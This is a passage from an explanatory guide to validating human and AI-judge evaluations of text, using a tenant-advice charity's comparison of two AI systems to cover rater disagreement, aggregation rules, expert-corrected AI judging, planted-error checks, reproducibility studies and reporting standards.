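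In the simulations, when Guerdan and colleagues decided whether to allow or block each text based on one person's rating, 30% of the decisions differed from those the whole population's ratings would have produced. Their tests on real data first covered one rating task and five AI models, and they later expanded these to 11 tasks and nine models. In the final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, AI judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using ratings that allowed several reasonable answers.

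Fairly high overall agreement doesn't show that every text has a single correct rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* re-examines ratings of 400 messages in which programmers described changes to their code. Six people rated how well each message explained what changed and why. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57 for "what" and 0.69 for "why". But at least two raters' scores were two or more points apart on 45% of the messages for "what" and 50% for "why", and alpha among those messages was only 0.24 and 0.40.

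Part of that drop is inevitable, because the researchers chose the messages for their disagreement and then measured agreement on them. Selecting texts this way can also make an AI judge look better than people. On the most disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo matched the median human rating much better than the human raters matched each other. When the researchers put one human rater in the AI's place and used only the other two to decide which summaries were disputed, that rater gained a similar advantage. An evaluator with a large enough panel can avoid the problem by using half the raters to find the disputed texts and the other half to measure agreement on them.

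The charity should decide what each criterion measures before it chooses a method:

| What the charity is judging | How to treat the ratings |
|---|---|
| A fact that someone can check, such as a notice period | Check it, and use estimated accuracy only to decide which verdicts to check first |
| Compliance with a published rule | Assume a single answer where the rule is clear, and report the unclear cases separately |
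| A professional judgement call | Let advisers mark several options as reasonable, and report how many accept each |
| What tenants understand or prefer | Report the share of tenants, because each response is a fact about that tenant |

### Reporting the spread of ratings

An answer can have a mean score of 3 because six people all gave it a 3, or because three gave it a 1 and three gave it a 5. In the first case the answer is mediocre, while in the second it may work very well for some tenants and badly for others. The charity can show the difference by publishing how many people gave each score.

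Majority votes can hide even more. Suppose 60% of tenants understand each of A's 100 answers. With a large panel, a majority will understand each answer, so the charity would report a success rate of 100% even though each answer confused 40% of tenants. For the tenants' claim, the charity should therefore average the individual responses rather than first take a vote on each answer.

A table can show how much the result for the advisers' claim depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three advisers judge every answer.

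| Advisers who found a serious error | Answers from A | Answers from B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 80 |
| One | 7 | 9 |
| Two | 2 | 5 |
| Three | 3 | 6 |

By majority vote, A has serious errors in 5% of its answers and just meets the charity's limit. If one adviser's verdict is enough to count an error, A's error rate is 12% and it fails. B fails under either rule, with rates of 11% and 20%. The charity should choose the rule before it sees the table.

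Neither rule is right for every answer. If one adviser found a wrong notice period and the other two missed it, the verdict should follow the statute, even against the majority. The charity should therefore settle factual disputes before it publishes the table. Listing each adviser's verdicts under a code name lets readers see whether the seven single objections to A came from one strict adviser or from several.

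Estimating how raters' judgements of a single answer vary takes far more raters than estimating an overall average. If half of all tenants would understand an answer, the share who understand it in a panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. The standard error falls to 10 points with 25 tenants and five points with 100. The charity can't afford such large panels for all 200 answers, but it could recruit one for the ten or so that matter most, such as answers to tenants who are about to be evicted.

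### Correcting an AI judge with expert ratings

An AI judge can score thousands of answers cheaply, but it may be systematically too strict or too lenient. Expert ratings of a small random sample can correct this. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, propose the following method, known as prediction-powered inference, for evaluations in companies:

corrected average = AI judge's average on all the answers − average of (AI score − expert score) in the sample

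Suppose an AI checker finds serious errors in 12% of 2,000 answers from B. Advisers check a random 200 of these and find serious errors in 16 (8%), while the checker flagged 22 of the same 200 (11%). The checker's rate on this sample is three percentage points too high, so the corrected figure for all 2,000 answers is 12 − 3 = 9%.

The advisers' 8% would also have been an unbiased estimate, so the benefit of using the checker is greater precision. If the advisers and the checker disagreed on only eight of the 200 answers, the margin of error at 95% confidence falls from about 3.8 points to about 3. A poor checker, with 30 disagreements for example, would make the corrected figure less precise than the advisers' figure alone.

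The sample has to be random. If advisers check only the answers that the checker flagged, they will see its false alarms but none of the errors it missed. The charity should also make a separate correction for each system, because the checker may miss a larger share of one system's errors.

The method corrects the AI judge towards the experts, so the experts' mistakes remain in the result. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) works out how many answers people need to review in such a design, but it assumes a single human rater and doesn't deal with unreliable ones. Ali and colleagues suggest having at least two experts grade each answer in the sample, and rewriting the rubric if their kappa is below 0.6. If the experts disagree on principle, a new rubric won't help, but the charity can make the correction separately under each standard.

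## Testing whether the evaluation can be trusted

The charity's raters may agree and still be wrong. Suppose three volunteers read the same 20 answers, each containing a serious legal error, and all three catch the error in the same 6 answers and miss it in the other 14. Their kappa is 1, but they have misjudged 70% of the answers.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed human evaluations of longer AI-written texts in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* and do not accept an agreement figure alone as evidence of quality. The charity needs other checks to find out whether its ratings are valid. It has no gold data for the 200 answers, but it can create a few cases for which it knows the right verdict. It can also check whether the result holds with other raters and matches what tenants do.

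| Check | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Raters can see faults of this kind | If these raters find no errors, there may still be many |
| Pairs with a known order | Raters can see a difference as large as the one built into the pairs | "No difference" between A and B may only mean that raters couldn't see one |
| Repeated texts | Each rater has a stable standard, though it may be the wrong one | Single verdicts are partly luck |
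| A second panel | The result doesn't depend on the particular people in the first panel | The result may be due to who took part |
| What readers do | The ratings predict the outcome that matters | The ratings record an impression and can't stand in for the outcome |

### Planted errors

A lawyer outside the panel takes 20 sound answers, ten from each system, and puts one serious legal error into each. The lawyer also checks 20 other answers and leaves them unchanged, so the charity can count false alarms too. The charity mixes all 40 with the real answers and excludes them from the results for A and B.

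Suppose the experts on the charity's panel are housing lawyers, and the charity wants to know whether volunteers could look for errors more cheaply. It counts an error as caught by a panel if most of the panel's members report it.

| Panel | Errors caught | Catch rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 6 of 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| Housing lawyers | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |

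Twenty errors give only a rough estimate of each rate, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap this wide.

The catch rate also changes how the charity should read the results for the real answers. It can look up every reported error in the statute and discard the false alarms. Missed errors leave nothing to look up, so it has to estimate them:

estimated error rate = share of answers with a confirmed error / catch rate

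Suppose the lawyers' confirmed errors affect 4 of A's 100 answers and 9 of B's. Dividing by 0.80 gives corrected error rates of about 5% for A and 11% for B. Only some of the claims the charity might make still hold after this correction.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| "Volunteers found serious errors in only 2% of A's answers, so A is safe." | No. At a catch rate of 30%, the true rate would be about 7%, and the uncertainty in the catch rate alone allows anything from 4% to 14%. |
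| "Fewer than 5% of A's answers contain a serious error." | No. The estimate is now 5%, and it would be 7% if the lawyers' true catch rate were 58%. |
| "B's answers contain fewer serious errors than A's." | No. The lawyers found more errors in B's answers. |
| "A's answers contain fewer serious errors than B's." | Not proved. The order stands if the lawyers catch the same share of both systems' errors, but with 100 questions the gap could be due to chance. |
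| "Tenants more often know what to do next after reading B's answers." | Yes. This claim is about understanding, which the test didn't measure. |

Planted errors may be easier or harder to see than natural ones. An editor who changes "two months" to "two weeks" may leave a later sentence that contradicts the change, which makes the error easier to notice. But a system that misinterprets a tenancy may make several related mistakes, which gives raters more chances to notice. The charity could plant real errors from earlier AI answers, but somebody has already noticed those, so they may be the easier ones to see. It should also include omissions, which people in an earlier experiment missed more often than contradictions.

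The charity can also estimate a catch rate for natural errors if two lawyers work separately. If one lawyer finds ten errors that check out against the statute, and the second lawyer caught seven of them, the second lawyer's estimated catch rate is about 70%. The true rate is lower if both lawyers tend to overlook the same errors.

Some of the volunteers may rent their homes. After the test, the charity must tell them which answers were false.

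### Known pairs, repeated texts and a second panel

The charity can make a pair in which one answer is known to be better by taking a clear answer and replacing the sentence that says where to send a complaint with a pleasantry of the same length. If the damaged version were shorter, tenants could pass by always choosing the longer text. Someone who guesses on 30 such pairs has about a 5% chance of getting 20 or more right. The charity should damage some answers slightly and others severely, to learn how small a difference its raters can detect. Like the test for choosing advisers, this check should leave out judgement calls.

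Having raters score some texts twice shows how much of their disagreement comes from inconsistency within each rater. Suppose two advisers score the same answers twice, and each adviser's two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.6. Even if both apply the same standard, their scores will have a correlation of only about 0.6 with each other. If the correlation between the advisers is actually 0.55, inconsistency explains nearly all the disagreement. If it is 0.2, they probably have different standards, and asking them to take more care won't help much.

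A second panel tests whether the result depends on the people in the first. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) describes a second panel of 425 new participants who rated translations and 120 who rated other generated texts. After a filtering step, their ratings correlated at around 0.8 with the first panel's. The researchers had also shortened the questionnaire, so they couldn't tell whether the remaining difference came from the people or the questions. The charity should keep the brief and the form the same and recruit the second panel by a different route.

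### What readers understand and do

The most direct check is to see what tenants do with an answer. The charity's tenants already write down their next step, so a lawyer can mark whether each step is safe. If errors are equally common in clear and confusing answers, the charity can use the estimated error rates to predict how many of every 100 tenants will have a step marked safe.

| | System A | System B |
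|---|---|---|
| Understand a sound answer | 58 | 69 |
| Understand a seriously wrong answer | 3 | 9 |
| Don't know what to do next | 39 | 22 |

B would help 11 more tenants than A but would also mislead six more. A clarity rating would count all 17 as successes. If the marked steps show many more unsafe choices than the table predicts, either the lawyers have missed more errors than the charity thought, or tenants who seem to understand an answer are misreading it.

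The charity could also phone tenants a month later and ask whether they met their deadline. If tenants who found their answer clear were no more likely to have met the deadline than those who didn't, the clarity ratings don't predict action. The comparison needs many tenants, because the outcome also depends on landlords, money and luck. The charity would have to assign tenants to A or B at random and have an adviser check each answer before a tenant relied on it.

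### When other teams repeat an evaluation

Few published evaluations include checks like these. Researchers have tested some evaluations by repeating them, but most papers don't give enough detail for that. *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, a review of five years of papers on language technology, estimates that other teams could repeat only about 5% of human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with the original researchers' help.

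ReproHum, a British-funded project with more than 20 partner laboratories, studied what makes a human evaluation repeatable. Its organisers chose published evaluations and assigned each to two laboratories. Each laboratory repeated the ratings for one criterion on one dataset, using the original texts and materials. The laboratories filled in a standard description of the experiment before starting and were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. In the first round, the teams repeated six evaluations and found major flaws in the design of all six. After that round, the organisers stopped trying to copy every detail, reasoning that a sound result should hold despite small changes.

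Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, bring together results for 26 criteria from 2023 to 2025. They measure how much the scores varied with a coefficient of variation, which is the spread of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for small samples. They call a value up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. Of the 26 results, 8 were good, 13 medium and 5 poor. For eight of the criteria, only one laboratory had finished repeating the evaluation.

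Scores can change when an evaluation is repeated, even if the ranking stays the same. In one study, a system's readability score fell from 4.71 out of 5 to 3.85 when a new panel judged it, but all three systems kept their order. A repeat with that result would support the charity's choice between A and B, but not a fixed pass mark. In another study, however, the system that had scored highest for preserving meaning came last in the repeat.

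In the case most like the charity's, two raters checked three systems' definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. In the original study, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions. In the repeat, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, which no longer gave a clear ranking. Belz and colleagues then gave the same task to AI models, which ranked the systems as the original raters had, and concluded that the original study was more likely to be right. This is weak support, because the models could make the same mistakes as the original raters.

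Larger panels tended to give more stable results. In 13 of the 14 cases with at least seven raters, the coefficient was below 23. Choosing between texts was more repeatable than scoring them one at a time, with an average coefficient of 16 for choosing and 23 for scoring. These are only associations, since the studies differed in many ways. The organisers were also able to include only studies whose authors agreed and supplied the details, so a typical evaluation may be harder to repeat.

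### A fluency study that two teams repeated

One of these studies, from 2021, tested DExperts, a method for steering a language model away from toxic text. Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 960 pairs of short continuations, 240 for each of four rival methods. Three workers judged each pair, choosing the more fluent text or rating the two as equal.

Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, repeated the fluency question with 96 people from Prolific. González-Corbelle, Vivel-Couso and colleagues (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-3*, asked 90 people from Prolific the original's questions about fluency, toxicity and relevance. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of choices for DExperts, "equal" and the rival, in that order. The figures come from Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*.

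| Rival | Original | Dinkar and colleagues | González-Corbelle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30 / 40 / 30 | 39 / 23 / 38 | 35 / 32 / 33 |
| DAPT | 26 / 39 / 35 | 42 / 19 / 40 | 30 / 29 / 41 |
| PPLM | 37 / 33 / 31 | 47 / 19 / 33 | 39 / 28 / 33 |
| GeDi | 36 / 35 / 28 | 45 / 20 / 35 | 36 / 29 / 35 |

If the most common choice counts as the finding, each team confirmed two of the four original findings, and the teams agreed with each other on three. Both used Prolific, which may be why their results were closer to each other than to the original. In several of these findings, the most common choice led by only one or two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

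The teams drew opposite conclusions. González-Corbelle and colleagues considered the whole evaluation reproducible because the scores had changed only moderately. Dinkar and colleagues reported a failure, partly because the rank correlation between their results and the original's was 0.8 and not statistically significant. That test is not very informative with only four rivals to rank, since a random order would reach a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six.

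Their stronger evidence comes from three further experiments on four batches of 30 pairs, the two with the highest agreement and the two with the lowest.

- They raised the number of raters per pair from three to 20. The results changed for every rival, and the verdict on DAPT reversed. Krippendorff's alpha had ranged from −0.08 to 0.35 with three raters and now ranged from 0.12 to 0.23, so the extreme values had been largely luck.
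- They invited the original 12 raters back after about a month. Seven returned, and their alpha with their own earlier answers was 0.46. Between different raters, alpha in these batches had averaged only 0.13, so inconsistency probably doesn't explain all the disagreement.
- They replaced the definition of fluency, "grammatically correct and coherent", with a longer one about grammar and repetition. Agreement rose in two batches and fell in none of the others except the two that had started highest.

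The last result looks like the same drift towards the average, so a better definition may not have helped. Dinkar and colleagues conclude that the original study collected too few ratings for a meaningful comparison. The original paper reported neither an agreement figure nor the number of workers, so readers could not easily have seen the problem.

### What a report should disclose

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) introduced a standard form for recording these details, and *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) describes the current version. The datasheet covers the systems, the sample of texts, the raters, each criterion and research ethics. Ideally, evaluators complete it before they collect any ratings and register it publicly, so that readers can see what changed later.

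The datasheet has no question specifically about blinding or who paid for the work, so the charity should add a question on each. The table combines them with the datasheet's questions. Its last column gives figures from Mei and colleagues, who checked 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025.

| Subject | What to disclose | How often papers do |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Where the raters came from, how many there were, and their relevant expertise and background | 77% give the number of raters, 35% the recruitment platform |
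| Training | The full brief, any practice, and what changed after it | About half include the guidelines |
| Payment | The amount and the expected time, or that raters were unpaid | 29% |
| Blinding | What raters knew or could guess about the source and the hoped-for result | No figure |
| Exclusions | The rule, when the evaluators set it, and how many raters and ratings it removed from each system | 6% describe any filtering |
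| Disagreement | Agreement for each criterion, each rater's consistency, and how the evaluators combined or settled verdicts | 46% report agreement between raters, about 30% say how they resolved disagreements |
| Conflicts of interest | Who funded the work, and whether any raters were authors, staff or acquaintances | No figure |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details that Mei and colleagues looked for, and none reported all 20. Only 9% gave statistical measures such as confidence intervals, and none calculated in advance how many ratings it needed. Of the papers that described their raters, 13% used their own authors as raters.

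These figures are based on a lenient count, because a paper got credit for saying anything at all about a subject. The figure for filtering may still be too low, since a paper that excluded nobody has no filtering to describe. The people who checked the papers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5 on yes-or-no questions, so small differences between the percentages mean little. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023) found a similar lack of information about raters in papers on computer-written humour and sarcasm, where a reader's age and culture can determine whether a joke works.

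A complete datasheet can still describe a bad design, so *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) also recommends pilots, more testing and correcting errors after publication.

### Judging someone else's evaluation

Suppose B's supplier sends the charity a report in which 94% of users rated B's legal answers as accurate. The charity should first check for any fault that could overturn the report's conclusion on its own.

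1. Compare the claim with who the raters were and what the form asked them. Users can say that legal advice seemed accurate, but most can't tell whether it was. The supplier's claim fails here, and more users wouldn't rescue it.
2. Look for evidence that the raters would have noticed a problem, such as planted errors or pairs with a known order. Without it, "raters found few errors" says little about how many there were.
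3. Look for anything that favoured one system, such as visible names, different raters for each system, raters with a stake in the result or hand-picked questions. Any of these could reverse a close comparison.
4. Find out when the evaluators chose the main criterion, the exclusions and the rule for combining ratings. If they chose after seeing the results, recalculate with a reasonable alternative. If the winner changes, the evaluation hasn't settled the question.
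5. Compare the gap between the systems with its margin of error, which must allow for the choice of raters as well as texts. If the margin includes zero, the report has shown neither a difference nor equality.
6. Ask whether the raters and questions resemble your own. A sound result for young enthusiasts may not hold for the charity's tenants.
7. Read the agreement figures for each criterion. Low agreement may mean that an average hides two opposing views. High agreement can't repair any of the faults above.
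8. List what is missing and ask the evaluators for it. A missing pay rate rarely changes the conclusion, but if they won't say who the raters were, nobody can complete the first step, and the charity shouldn't rely on the result.
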